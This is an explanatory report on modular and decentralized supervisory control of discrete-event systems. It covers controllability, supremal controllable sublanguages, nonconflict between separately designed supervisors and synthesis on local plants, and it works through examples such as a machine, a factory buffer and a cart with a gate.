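# Modular and decentralized supervisory control of discrete-event systems

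## What is a supervisor, and why divide it into parts?

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering that deals with discrete-event systems. The state of such a system changes only when an event occurs, such as a machine starting a job, a packet arriving, or a vehicle passing a stoplight. The theory gives methods for computing a supervisor, a controller that watches events as they occur. The supervisor never makes an event happen, but it forbids some of the possible next events so that the system stays within a specification.

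A single supervisor for a large system can become too big to compute. If the system is spread over several sites, there may be no one place where a controller could observe everything. Much of the theory is therefore about using several supervisors, each with part of the job, and when they can together achieve what a single one would.

W. Murray Wonham began the field in the 1980s with Peter Ramadge, whom he had taught in 1979 and who became his doctoral student, according to a memorial from the University of Toronto (2023). Their first paper went to a workshop in Rome in June 1981 and was published in 1982. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the response ranged from indifference to hostility. Computer scientists thought the use of finite automata trivial, and control engineers thought it impractical. One anonymous reviewer wrote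 that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The full version, Ramadge and Wonham (1987), *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, was accepted only by a third journal. Arnold and Nivat had anticipated some of the ideas in 1980, but neither group learned of the other's work until 1992.

### Events, states and languages

The standard small example comes from a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. A machine is idle, working or down. Four events move it between these states:

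- α (start) takes it from idle to working.
- β (finish) takes it from working back to idle.
- λ (breakdown) takes it from working to down.
- μ (repair) takes it from down to idle.

This kind of description is called an automaton. It has a set of states, an initial state and a list of which event leads from one state to the next. It records the order of events but not their timing.

A run of the machine is then a string of events, such as αβαλμ, and a set of strings is a language. The generated language L of an automaton contains every string that it can produce from its initial state. For the machine,

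L = (αβ + αλμ)*(ε + α + αλ),

where + means "or", the star means any number of repetitions and ε is the empty string. In words: the machine completes some number of cycles, and then it has either done nothing more, or started, or started and broken down. L is prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every initial part of each of its strings. This has to be so, because a machine that has produced αλμ must have produced α and αλ on the way. For a language K that lacks the property, the prefix closure K̄ is K together with all the initial parts of its strings.

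Some strings in L leave a task unfinished, so the designer marks the states that represent completed tasks. Here the idle state is marked, and the marked language Lₘ = (αβ + αλμ)* contains the strings that end there. An automaton is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every state it can get into, that is, if L̄ₘ = L. The machine is nonblocking, but without the repair event it would not be, because a breakdown would leave it down permanently. A system is also blocking if it can get stuck in a loop with no path to a marked state, even though it keeps moving.

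The synchronous product builds a larger system from smaller ones. Its component automata must take shared events together, but each takes its other events independently. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) gives the example of an office printer with three states and a user with two. They share the events "start", "manual stop" and "finish". Only the printer can break down, and only the user can collect the printouts. Each state of the product pairs a printer state with a user state. After a job finishes, the printer is idle and could start again, but because "start" is a shared event, it can't occur until the user has collected the printouts. The joint system can reach four of the six possible pairs.

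### What a supervisor can enforce

The plant is the system to be controlled, including everything it could do without a supervisor. Each of its events is either controllable, meaning that a supervisor can forbid it, or uncontrollable, meaning that a supervisor cannot. For the machine, it is natural to treat start and repair as controllable, and finish and breakdown as uncontrollable.

Formally, a supervisor is a function that assigns to every string in L a set of permitted next events, which must include all the uncontrollable events. The function takes the whole string as input because the plant's current state may not be enough to determine which events to permit. In Cai's example, the owner of a printer wants to fix it after its first breakdown and sell it after its second. The printer is in the same broken state both times, so the supervisor has to count the breakdowns. In practice, the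 supervisor is usually another automaton that runs in step with the plant and uses its states as memory.

Now let K be the behaviour that the designer would like. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄,

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and K̄Σᵤ is the set of strings made by adding one such event to a string in K̄. In words: if the system has so far kept to the specification, and an uncontrollable event is possible in the plant, then the system still keeps to the specification after that event.

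The requirement that the machine never break down is K = (αβ)*. The string α is in K̄, and λ can follow it in the plant, but αλ is not in K̄, so K is not controllable. No supervisor can prevent a breakdown once the machine is working, so the only way to guarantee that it never breaks down is to keep it from starting.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that for a nonempty K inside L, some supervisor makes the plant generate precisely K if and only if K is prefix-closed and controllable. The example shows why controllability is necessary, since a supervisor cannot stop an uncontrollable event that leads out of K̄. Conversely, if K meets both conditions, the supervisor can forbid, after each string in K̄, those controllable events that the plant could execute and that would lead out of K̄. Only uncontrollable events could then lead out of K̄, and controllability rules those out.

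A second version of the result covers completed tasks. If the plant is nonblocking and K is a nonempty subset of Lₘ, a supervisor can achieve K as the marked language of a nonblocking controlled system if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K. The equation means that any beginning of a string in K that counts as a completed task in the plant must itself belong to K. This is required because the supervisor only restricts what the plant does, while the plant's marking determines which tasks are complete.

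### The largest controllable part of a specification

When a specification is not controllable, the designer has to settle for a controllable part of it. Safety alone is a poor guide to which part, because forbidding every controllable event is often safe but useless. The designer wants a maximally permissive supervisor, one that forbids only what the specification requires it to forbid. It is not obvious that a single best choice exists, because there might be several controllable parts, none containing the others, and no larger controllable part containing them all.

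For controllable languages this cannot happen, because the union of two of them is again controllable. To see why, let K₁ and K₂ be controllable, and let s be an initial part of some string in their union. Then s is an initial part of a string in at least one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event σ can follow s in the plant, then sσ is in K̄₁ because K₁ is controllable, so it is also in the closure of the union. The same argument works for any number of languages, including infinitely many, so the union of all the controllable languages inside K is controllable. This union is the largest controllable language inside K, called the supremal controllable sublanguage of K and written K↑. If it is empty, no supervisor can keep the plant within K.

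The union of two controllable solutions can leave more freedom than either alone and be just as safe, as another of Cai's printer examples shows. This printer must break down at most once, and after a breakdown the owner can have it fixed or sell it. One controllable solution forbids fixing, so the owner has to sell. Another forbids selling and allows fixing, but forbids restarting the printer once it is fixed. Their union allows both fixing and selling, and forbids only the restart after a fix.

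A best solution exists in this setting, but Ramadge and Wonham warn that one need not exist in some extensions of the model, for instance when communication takes time or events can occur simultaneously.

The definition of K↑ as a union of possibly infinitely many languages does not say how to compute it. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, solved this by describing K↑ as a fixpoint. Define an operator on languages by

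Ω(J) = K ∩ sup{T : T = T̄ and TΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ J̄}.

Here T ranges over the prefix-closed languages from which no possible uncontrollable event leads outside J̄, and "sup" denotes the largest of them. K↑ is the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. The iteration for finding it starts with J₀ = K and sets Jᵢ₊₁ = Ω(Jᵢ). When finite automata represent both the plant and the specification, the sequence stops changing after finitely many steps, at K↑.

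On automata, the computation alternates between two steps until there is nothing left to delete. The first step deletes every state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the specification. The second deletes every state that can no longer reach a marked state, along with any that the system can no longer reach. If the plant has m states and the specification has n, there are at most mn pairs of states at first. Every round that changes anything deletes at least one pair, so the process ends after at most mn rounds.

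In Cai's example of a warehouse robot, one round is not enough. The robot starts at place 0 and must reach a drop-off at place 5 without ever entering place 6, where people work. Only the moves guarded by traffic lights are controllable. One route goes from 0 to 1 (with a light), then to 1′ (no light) and then to a shelf at 4 (with a light). From 4 the robot can continue towards the drop-off, but it can also turn into place 6, and there is no light to stop it. Other routes run through places 2 and 3. The specification is the whole map without place 6.

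| Round | Places with an uncontrollable way out | Places then unable to reach the drop-off | Places left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1′ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 0, 2, 3, 5 |

A third check finds nothing to delete, so the supervisor keeps the light between 0 and 1 red, three moves before the one that would take the robot in among the workers. Stopping the robot at 1′, just before the shelf, would be enough for safety, but the robot would be stuck there, unable to finish its task. Since the move from 1 to 1′ has no light, the supervisor must keep the robot from reaching 1.

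### Why one supervisor is often not enough

This computation takes polynomial time in m and n, but m is the number of states of the whole plant, which is usually a product of many components. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with 10 machines of 5 states each. Its model has 5¹⁰ states, about 10 million, and each additional machine multiplies that number by five. Early attempts to apply the theory in industry ran into this problem, known as state explosion.

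The finished supervisor may still be small. In the best-known toy example of the 1989 survey, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms. They must never meet, but must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The joint plant has 25 states, but a supervisor with two states is enough. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor keeps the other in its own. However, the method derived this supervisor from the 25-state product, and the product becomes unmanageably large as components are added.

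One way to handle a large system is to use a compact representation, which can avoid listing every state. Wonham and colleagues cite a successful synthesis for the patient table of an MRI scanner, a system with more than 6 billion states. The other way is to divide the work.

Ramadge and Wonham use a small factory to show the benefit of dividing a supervisor. Two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. Each machine can be idle, working or down, so the plant has 27 states. The buffer must not overflow, and it must not be empty when the third machine needs a part. The first two machines must be repaired in the order in which they broke down, and the third has priority for repair over both. A single supervisor for all these requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions, too many to print in the paper, and no part of it visibly corresponds to the requirements it enforces.

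Their alternative is a set of small supervisors. One tracks the number of empty places in the buffer minus the number of feeding machines at work, and prevents either feeding machine from starting when the difference is zero. Another counts the parts in the buffer and prevents the third machine from starting when the buffer is empty. Two more control the repairs. An event can occur only if every supervisor permits it. Together, they permit and forbid exactly what the 96-state supervisor does, and an engineer can see what each one is for.

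Dividing the supervisor can also reduce computation. Suppose two specifications have n states each and the plant has m. Combining the specifications and then checking controllability takes on the order of n²m steps, whereas checking them one at a time takes on the order of nm. These are upper bounds, so they suggest a reduction but don't prove one in every case. Checking the specifications separately also doesn't divide the plant, so m can still be enormous.

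The other reason for dividing a supervisor is that sensors and actuators are often in different places. On a communication link, the controller at the sending end can observe that a packet has been sent and may be able to hold back the next one, but only the controller at the receiving end can directly observe whether the packet arrived. Even with unlimited computing power, neither controller could carry out a policy that depends on events it cannot observe.

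These two reasons lead to two different problems. In modular control, the division is by task. Each supervisor enforces one part of the specification, but all of them can observe every event and forbid any controllable one. In decentralized control, the division is by access to events, so each supervisor observes only some events and can forbid only some of the controllable ones. Ramadge and Wonham describe decentralized control as modular control with partial information and partial control added. Under these limits, supervisors may be unable to achieve a specification even if it is controllable. The specification must also be co-observable, which means roughly that whenever an event has to be forbidden, some supervisor able to forbid it can determine this from the events it has observed.

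The literature does not always distinguish "modular" from "decentralized". Wonham and colleagues call the early modular work "decentralized", and the standard monograph, Wonham and Cai (2019), *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, presents decentralized supervision as a "horizontal modularity" for coping with scale and treats partial observation separately. In this report, "modular" means division by task, and "decentralized" means division by observation and control.

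Modular control came first. In *Modular Feedback Logic for Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) asked when a condition that the plant's states must always satisfy can be split into simpler conditions, joined by "and" or "or", with the control for each designed separately. In *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham and Ramadge (1988) did the same for the plant's whole behaviour, using a specification that is the intersection of several restrictions. In both papers, the separate designs combine correctly only under certain conditions. The main danger is blocking, where two supervisors each leave the plant a way to finish its tasks but together leave it none. This cannot happen if the languages they enforce are nonconflicting, meaning that every beginning of a task that both allow can be extended to a complete task that both allow.

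## When do separately designed supervisors add up to the right one?

Several supervisors can control the same plant under a simple rule: an event may occur only if all of them permit it. Suppose that f and g are two supervisors, so that f(s) and g(s) are the sets of events they permit after the string s. Their conjunction, written f ∧ g, is the supervisor

(f ∧ g)(s) = f(s) ∩ g(s).

This is a valid supervisor because f(s) and g(s) each contain all the uncontrollable events, so their intersection does too. To build it, an engineer runs the automata for f and g in parallel and lets either forbid an event. Ramadge and Wonham point out that the order and grouping of the supervisors make no difference. An engineer can therefore add another supervisor later without redesigning the existing ones, although the enlarged set may behave badly.

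Let L(f) be the language that the plant generates under f, and Lₘ(f) the set of tasks that it completes. For the conjunction,

L(f ∧ g) = L(f) ∩ L(g) and Lₘ(f ∧ g) = Lₘ(f) ∩ Lₘ(g).

The equation for generated strings follows by induction on their length. The empty string is in all three languages. If a string s is in all three, then an event σ can follow it under f ∧ g exactly when the plant can execute σ and both f and g permit it. These are also the conditions for sσ to be in both L(f) and L(g). The equation for completed tasks then follows, because supervisors do not affect which strings the plant marks.

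Conjunction therefore preserves safety. If f keeps the plant from breaking one rule and g keeps it from breaking another, the plant breaks neither under f ∧ g. However, it may reach a state from which it cannot complete any task.

### Two users and two resources

Suppose two users share two resources, A and B. User 1 takes A, then B, then releases both. User 2 takes B, then A, then releases both. A supervisor can stop a user from taking a resource but not from releasing one.

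Each user has three states, numbered by how many resources the user holds. In the joint state (1, 0), for example, user 1 holds A and user 2 holds nothing. The plant has 9 joint states, and only (0, 0) is marked. In some of these states, both users hold the same resource, because the plant alone does not prevent it.

One supervisor prevents the users from holding A at the same time. User 1 holds A in states 1 and 2, and user 2 holds it only in state 2, so this supervisor has to keep the plant out of (1, 2) and (2, 2). Another supervisor does the same for B and has to keep the plant out of (2, 1) and (2, 2). Each is maximally permissive for its own rule. The table compares them with their conjunction and with a single supervisor computed for both rules.

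| Joint state | Situation | Guard of A | Guard of B | Both guards | Single supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0), (2, 0) | At most one user holds anything | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| (1, 1) | User 1 holds A, user 2 holds B | keeps | keeps | keeps | removes |
| (2, 1) | Both hold B | keeps | removes | removes | removes |
| (1, 2) | Both hold A | removes | keeps | removes | removes |
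| (2, 2) | Both hold A and B | removes | removes | removes | removes |
| States kept | | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The state to check is (1, 1). If only the guard of A is running, user 1 can take B, because this supervisor has no rule about B. User 1 then releases both resources, and user 2 can take A and finish. If only the guard of B is running, user 2 can take A and finish, and user 1 can then finish too. So each supervisor is nonblocking on its own.

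When both guards are running, the guard of B prevents user 1 from taking B, and the guard of A prevents user 2 from taking A. Neither user can release anything before holding both resources, so the system deadlocks.

The single supervisor deletes (1, 1) because no marked state is reachable from it under the two rules. It must then prevent user 2 from taking B while user 1 holds A, and user 1 from taking A while user 2 holds B, so in effect the users take turns. Neither rule alone requires this restriction, so neither guard imposes it.

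A conflict can also be a livelock, in which the system keeps moving but never finishes. This would happen here if each waiting user kept checking whether the missing resource was free. Wonham and colleagues describe both outcomes and call supervisors designed in this way "myopic" because each is designed without considering the effect of the others.

Whether the two guards conflict depends on the plant. If user 2 also took A before B, the guard of A would let only one user at a time hold anything. The guard of B would then have nothing left to disable, and five states would remain under both guards, with no deadlock.

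### The nonconflict condition

In the original example, let s be the string in which user 1 takes A and then user 2 takes B. Under the guard of A, s can continue to a completed task with user 1 taking B. Under the guard of B, s can continue to a completed task with user 2 taking A. No continuation of s completes a task under both guards.

The general condition compares two ways of combining languages. Let K₁ and K₂ be two languages and K = K₁ ∩ K₂ their intersection. Every initial part of a string in K is an initial part of a string in K₁ and of a string in K₂, so K̄ is always contained in K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂. The languages are nonconflicting if the two sets are equal, so that every shared beginning of a task extends to a shared complete task:

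K̄ = K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂.

The string s above is in K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ but not in K̄, so the two guards conflict.

If f and g are nonblocking supervisors, then their conjunction f ∧ g is nonblocking if and only if Lₘ(f) and Lₘ(g) are nonconflicting.

The proof follows from the definitions. Let M₁ = Lₘ(f), M₂ = Lₘ(g) and M = M₁ ∩ M₂. The conjunction completes the tasks in M and generates the strings in L(f) ∩ L(g), so it is nonblocking if M̄ = L(f) ∩ L(g). Because f and g are each nonblocking, L(f) = M̄₁ and L(g) = M̄₂. The requirement is therefore M̄ = M̄₁ ∩ M̄₂, which is the definition of nonconflict.

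This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so no weaker one would be enough. If two nonblocking supervisors conflict, then with both in force the plant can execute at least one string after which it can no longer complete a task.

### Controllability and the best joint behaviour

The intersection K = K₁ ∩ K₂ of two controllable specifications is not always controllable, but it is when K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting.

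Let s be a string in K̄ and σ an uncontrollable event that can follow s in the plant. Then s is in both K̄₁ and K̄₂. Because K₁ and K₂ are controllable, sσ is also in both K̄₁ and K̄₂. Nonconflict means that K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ = K̄, so sσ is in K̄, as controllability of K requires.

A nonblocking supervisor for K also requires K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K. If K₁ and K₂ both have this property, so does their intersection K, even if K₁ and K₂ conflict. Any string in K̄ ∩ Lₘ is also in K̄₁ ∩ Lₘ = K₁ and K̄₂ ∩ Lₘ = K₂, so it is in K.

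Controllability can fail when nonconflict does not hold, as in this example. A shop can accept an order (a). The customer may then ask for delivery (u), which the shop cannot prevent, and the shop can send the goods by van (b) or by post (c). A string is marked if, after it, the shop has accepted no order, has accepted an order that the customer will collect, or has sent the goods, so Lₘ = {ε, a, aub, auc}.

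Suppose that one requirement rules out the post and another rules out the van. Then

K₁ = {ε, a, aub} and K₂ = {ε, a, auc}.

Each is controllable, because under it the shop can still complete the order after a request for delivery. Their intersection, K = {ε, a}, is not controllable, because the customer may ask for delivery once the shop has accepted an order, and au is not in K̄. The largest controllable part of K is {ε}, so the right policy under both requirements is to accept no orders. Two separately designed supervisors would let the shop accept an order and then leave it stuck if the customer asked for delivery.

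The same example bears on maximal permissiveness. An engineer would like to compute K₁↑ and K₂↑, the largest controllable parts of the two specifications, and intersect them to get the optimum for the two specifications together. If K₁↑ and K₂↑ are nonconflicting, this works:

K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ = (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑.

The joint optimum (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ is always contained in K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑. It is controllable and lies inside K₁, so it is part of K₁↑, the largest such language. By the same reasoning, it is part of K₂↑. The reverse inclusion holds if K₁↑ and K₂↑ are nonconflicting, because their intersection is then controllable. Since that intersection also lies inside K₁ ∩ K₂, it is contained in (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑.

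Separately optimal supervisors therefore never forbid anything that the best single supervisor would permit, but they may permit too much. In the shop, K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ is {ε, a}, while the joint optimum is {ε}.

Nonconflict is sufficient but not necessary for controllability and for the equation between optima. In the two-user example, the guards conflict but the equation still holds. No completed task passes through the deadlocked state (1, 1), so the intersection of the guards' marked languages contains the same completed tasks as the single supervisor's. However, the conjunction generates all of K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂, including prefixes that cannot be extended to a completed task. An engineer who compared only the completed tasks would therefore miss the deadlock.

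### More than two supervisors

For any number of languages K₁, …, Kₙ with intersection K, nonconflict means that K̄ = K̄₁ ∩ … ∩ K̄ₙ. Checking the languages in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a loaded machine can finish a workpiece with any of three tools, and each of three supervisors rules out a different tool. Any two supervisors leave one tool available, so no pair conflicts, but all three together leave none, so a loaded workpiece can't be finished.

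More recent work often states the condition in terms of automata. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines supervisors S₁, …, Sₙ as nonconflicting if their synchronous product S₁ ∥ … ∥ Sₙ is nonblocking. Each Sᵢ represents the plant's behaviour under one requirement, so the product represents its behaviour under all of them.

The synchronous product can also combine the languages of supervisors with different sets of events, for instance when each supervisor belongs to a different part of the plant. Intersection is unsuitable in this case because a string in one language may omit events that occur in the other. Two languages K₁ and K₂ are synchronously nonconflicting if the prefix closure of K₁ ∥ K₂ equals K̄₁ ∥ K̄₂. When both languages have the same events, this is the ordinary nonconflict condition.

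### Safety requirements never conflict

Many requirements only prohibit something, such as a buffer overflowing or two users holding the same resource at once. The strings that obey such a rule form a prefix-closed language, because a run that has not broken the rule had not broken it at any earlier point.

Any two prefix-closed languages are nonconflicting. If K₁ and K₂ are prefix-closed, then K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ = K₁ ∩ K₂. This intersection is also prefix-closed, so it equals its own closure K̄. Every string in a prefix-closed language already counts as complete, so a prefix shared by both languages needs no extension.

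The largest controllable part of a prefix-closed language is prefix-closed too. The definition of controllability refers only to K̄, so adding the missing initial parts to a controllable language leaves it controllable. If K is prefix-closed, the added strings also stay inside K. As K↑ is already the largest controllable language inside K, it must have contained them from the start. For prefix-closed specifications, then,

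(K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ = K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑

always holds. An engineer can compute a maximally permissive supervisor for each safety rule separately and run them together, and the plant will have all the freedom that the rules jointly allow.

This result does not rule out deadlock. The language {ε}, in which no event ever occurs, is prefix-closed and breaks no rule of this kind. The rules for A and B in the two-user example are also prefix-closed, so the result applies to them. Together, the two guards keep exactly the six states that a single supervisor would keep if it were computed for the same two rules and ignored the marked state. One of the six is the deadlock, which is safe because each resource has only one holder. Dividing the supervisor loses nothing here, but only because a single supervisor designed for safety alone would also allow the deadlock.

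This is consistent with the theorem on nonblocking supervisors, which concerns the marked languages Lₘ(f) and Lₘ(g). These languages contain only the strings that complete a task in the plant. For the two users, those strings end with both users holding nothing, and the languages are not prefix-closed. If every state were marked, the languages would be prefix-closed, so the guards would be nonconflicting and their conjunction nonblocking. The users would still be stuck in (1, 1), because marking a state does not add a transition out of it.

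The result is still useful when tasks must be finished. An engineer can first combine the safety supervisors without checking for conflict, then test whether the plant is nonblocking under all of them together. If it is, the design is complete. The combined supervisors allow the largest safe behaviour, and any nonblocking supervisor that obeys the same rules must stay within that behaviour, so they are also the most permissive nonblocking solution.

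### The factory with one buffer

This analysis applies to Ramadge and Wonham's factory example, in which two machines feed a buffer and a third empties it. The 27-state plant has 108 transitions, because each machine has four events and each event can occur in any of the nine joint states of the other two machines.

Ramadge and Wonham combined all the specifications into one automaton, which has 32 states and 248 transitions when the buffer limit is 3. They then used this automaton and the plant to compute a single supervisor with 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors, each enforcing one rule, can replace it. Two keep the buffer from overflowing or running empty. The other two set the order of repairs, so that the third machine is repaired first and the feeding machines are repaired in the order they broke down.

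All four rules are prefix-closed, but only the rule against overflow requires a supervisor to act early. A working machine may finish at any moment, and a supervisor cannot prevent it from putting its part into the buffer, so waiting until the buffer is full would be too late. The supervisor therefore subtracts the number of feeding machines at work from the number of empty places, in effect reserving a place for every part in progress. If a feeding machine breaks down, it discards its workpiece, and the reserved place becomes free again.

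The other three rules are controllable as they stand, because only starts and repairs can break them, and a supervisor can disable both.

By the result for prefix-closed languages, the four supervisors together allow everything that the four rules jointly allow. They also do not block if a task is complete when all the machines are idle, as in the model of a single machine. If the third machine is down, no supervisor forbids its repair. After that, the feeding machine that broke down first can be repaired, and then the other one. Any machine still working can finish, since a place is reserved for its part. These steps return every machine to idle without any new starts, so the buffer supervisors, which forbid only starts, cannot prevent them. Even if a complete task also required an empty buffer, the third machine could then process the remaining parts one at a time.

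The plant is therefore nonblocking under the four supervisors, and together they enforce the same behavior as the 96-state supervisor. The two-user example fails because each user waits for the other to release something. The factory has no such circular waiting. A feeding machine may have to wait for another machine to be repaired, but the third machine doesn't have to wait for any other repair.

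### What the division saves

Dividing the specification reduces the work of checking controllability. Suppose the plant has m states and each of two specifications has n. To check one specification, an algorithm examines pairs of a plant state and a specification state, so its running time grows at most in proportion to nm, written O(nm). Checking the two specifications separately doubles this time, which is still O(nm). If an engineer combines them first, the joint specification can have n² states, and checking it takes O(n²m) time.

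The gap widens quickly with more specifications. For k specifications with n states each, checking them separately gives a bound proportional to knm, while combining them gives one proportional to nᵏm. For ten specifications with four states each, these expressions equal 40m and about 1,000,000m.

Modular design is still used. In *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System Cascading Failures*, Alrousan, Wang and Lin (2025) apply it to electricity grids, where one component's failure can make others trip in sequence until part or all of the grid shuts down. Their earlier method for this problem used a supervisor that looks ahead while the grid is running. It also added events that a supervisor can force to occur, which the basic theory does not have.

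The comparison between O(nm) and O(n²m) leaves out the computation needed to check for conflict. Prefix-closed specifications that need no guarantee against blocking don't require this check. Otherwise, the obvious method is to build the product of all the supervisors and check whether it is nonblocking, but this product can be as large as the single supervisor the engineer was trying to avoid. The check can become infeasible with many modules. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) proved in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* that many problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known for them.

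If the check finds a conflict, deleting the blocking states from the product gives a correct solution when no uncontrollable event leads into them. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) includes this construction, but the construction produces one huge supervisor and loses the advantage of having several. The paper pursues an alternative that keeps the separate supervisors and adds a coordinator, a further supervisor that keeps them from blocking one another.

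## When can a supervisor be computed from only part of the plant?

Checking specifications separately avoids combining them, but each check still runs over all m states of the plant. Leaving out the components that a specification does not concern saves more computation.

### The local plant

Suppose the plant is the synchronous product of components G₁, …, G_N, where Gₖ has the event set Σₖ, and a specification E refers to the events in Σ_E. The local plant for E is the product of those components that share at least one event with the specification:

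G_E = ∥ {Gₖ : Σₖ ∩ Σ_E ≠ ∅}.

*Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (Liu, Cai and Cai, 2025) uses this definition in the first step of a method for large systems. For each specification, the method computes the largest controllable part of Lₘ(G_E) ∥ E, as if G_E were the whole plant. In the workcell with 10 machines of 5 states each, a specification that concerns three machines has a local plant of 125 states, while the whole plant has about 10 million.

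The size of the local plant depends on how many components the specification involves. In Ramadge and Wonham's factory, the rule on repair order involves only the two feeding machines, so its local plant has 9 states rather than 27. The other three rules each involve all three machines, so their local plant is the whole factory.

### Safe, but possibly too strict

A supervisor computed on the local plant is still safe in the whole plant. Let L₁ be the language of the local plant and L₂ that of the remaining components, so that the whole plant generates L = L₁ ∥ L₂. Suppose the local supervisor keeps the local plant within a prefix-closed language S that is controllable with respect to L₁. Take a string in S ∥ L₂ and an uncontrollable event σ that can follow it in the whole plant. If σ belongs to the local plant, then the local plant can execute it, so S permits it because S is controllable.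 If σ does not belong to the local plant, the local supervisor does not restrict it. In both cases the system stays within S ∥ L₂, so the supervisor never has to disable an uncontrollable event.

The drawback is that the local plant may be able to do things that the full plant cannot. A component left out of the local plant might already prevent the event that the local supervisor guards against.

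Suppose a cart can leave its depot for a track and return. From the track it can pass a gate to a junction, and from the junction it can enter a zone where people work. Leaving and returning are controllable, but passing the gate and entering the zone are not. The gate is a second component. It starts closed, and its opening and closing are controllable. The two components share the event "pass", which can occur only when the gate is open. The specification is that "enter" never occurs.

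Only the cart has the event "enter", so the local plant is the cart alone. In this model, once the cart is on the track, it can always pass the gate and enter the zone, and no supervisor can stop it, so the local supervisor must keep the cart in the depot permanently. A supervisor computed from both components lets the cart use the track while the gate is closed.

| Cart | Gate closed | Gate open |
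|---|---|---|
| In the depot | both supervisors allow | both supervisors allow |
| On the track | only the full-plant supervisor allows | neither allows |
| At the junction or in the zone | neither allows | neither allows |

The full-plant supervisor keeps the gate from opening while the cart is on the track, and keeps the cart in the depot while the gate is open. The local supervisor can do neither, because its model does not include the gate.

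### When the missing components make no difference

In 1988, Lin and Wonham studied a condition for local synthesis called local controllability. The cart and the gate make it easy to compare several later conditions.

The simplest condition is that the components share no events. A component outside the local plant then cannot rule out any event inside it. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) describes de Queiroz and Cury's local modular approach, which uses this setting, in a review of earlier methods. Each specification gets its own local plant, and the local supervisors together do exactly what the best single supervisor would, provided that they are nonconflicting. That condition can fail even when the components share no events, as with the two users in the last section, whose guards deadlock.

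An engineer can check for shared events by comparing the components' event lists, without building any product. If some components share events, the engineer can restructure the plant. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) cites a result that any system composed of automata with variables can be rearranged so that no two components share events or variables. One way to remove shared events is to merge the components that share them, but if a chain of shared events links all the components, merging them produces the whole plant again.

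Sharing events is harmless if all the shared events are controllable. Willner and Heymann proved this in 1991 for prefix-closed specifications that can be split into one part per component. If "pass" were controllable, both the local and the full-plant supervisor would let the cart onto the track and forbid it only from passing the gate. Checking this condition also requires only the lists of events.

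Another approach is to enlarge the local plant. Åkesson, Flordal and Fabian (2002), in *Exploiting Modularity for Synthesis and Verification of Supervisors*, start with the components that share an uncontrollable event with the specification. They then repeatedly add every component that shares an uncontrollable event with one already included, until there are no more to add. No excluded component can prevent an uncontrollable event in the included ones, so the resulting supervisor is maximally permissive with respect to safety. For the cart, the procedure adds the gate because of "pass", which removes the loss.

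Åkesson and colleagues tested their algorithms on a model of a car's central locking system with about 750 million reachable states. The model has 35 specifications and 18 plant components with two states each. In a version where some specifications were not controllable, the new supervisors had 280 states in total, and the computation took well under a second. The plant components share no events with one another, which is the most favourable case. When they merged parts of the model to make the problem harder, Åkesson and colleagues found that maximally permissive synthesis was sensitive to how much the components interact.

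### Mutual controllability and control consistency

Components may also share uncontrollable events without loss if no component can prevent such an event when another can execute it, which is the idea of mutual controllability. The cart and the gate fail this condition because a closed gate prevents "pass" when the cart could otherwise pass.

Komenda, Lin and van Schuppen (2019), in *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, use a stronger version called global mutual controllability. Let P₁ be the natural projection onto component 1, which erases from a string every event that the component does not have. Then P₁⁻¹(L₁) is the set of all strings in which component 1 behaves as its own model allows. The condition is

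P₁⁻¹(L₁)Σᵤ ∩ P₂⁻¹(L₂) ⊆ P₁⁻¹(L₁),

together with the same inclusion with 1 and 2 exchanged. An algorithm can check it on the product of two components, so a plant with many components requires many small products but never the whole one.

However, few realistic plants satisfy this version. Component 2 never rules out an uncontrollable event that only component 1 has, so the inclusion requires component 1 to be able to execute that event at any time. A machine that can break down only while it is working violates this requirement. The factory therefore violates it too, although its machines share no events and local synthesis loses nothing there. Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2014), in *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control*, also list mutual controllability among the restrictive conditions that led them to look for alternatives.

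A more discriminating test comes from hierarchical control, in which engineers design a supervisor on a simplified model of the plant. It asks for two properties of the projection onto the local plant:

- The projection is an observer. Whatever the whole plant has done so far, it can still carry out every continuation that its projected behaviour allows.
- The projection is locally control consistent. If an uncontrollable local event can occur after some events outside the local plant, it can also occur after uncontrollable outside events only, or after none.

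Komenda and Masopust explain that these properties ensure that a controllable behaviour of the whole plant remains controllable after projection. The local optimum then includes everything that the global optimum allows locally.

For the cart, the projection is an observer, since the gate can always open. Local control consistency fails because, with the gate closed, "pass" can occur only after "open", which is controllable. If the gate could open by itself, local control consistency would hold. The full-plant supervisor would then also have to keep the cart in the depot, so the local supervisor would be no more restrictive. Mutual controllability would still fail, so it is not a necessary condition.

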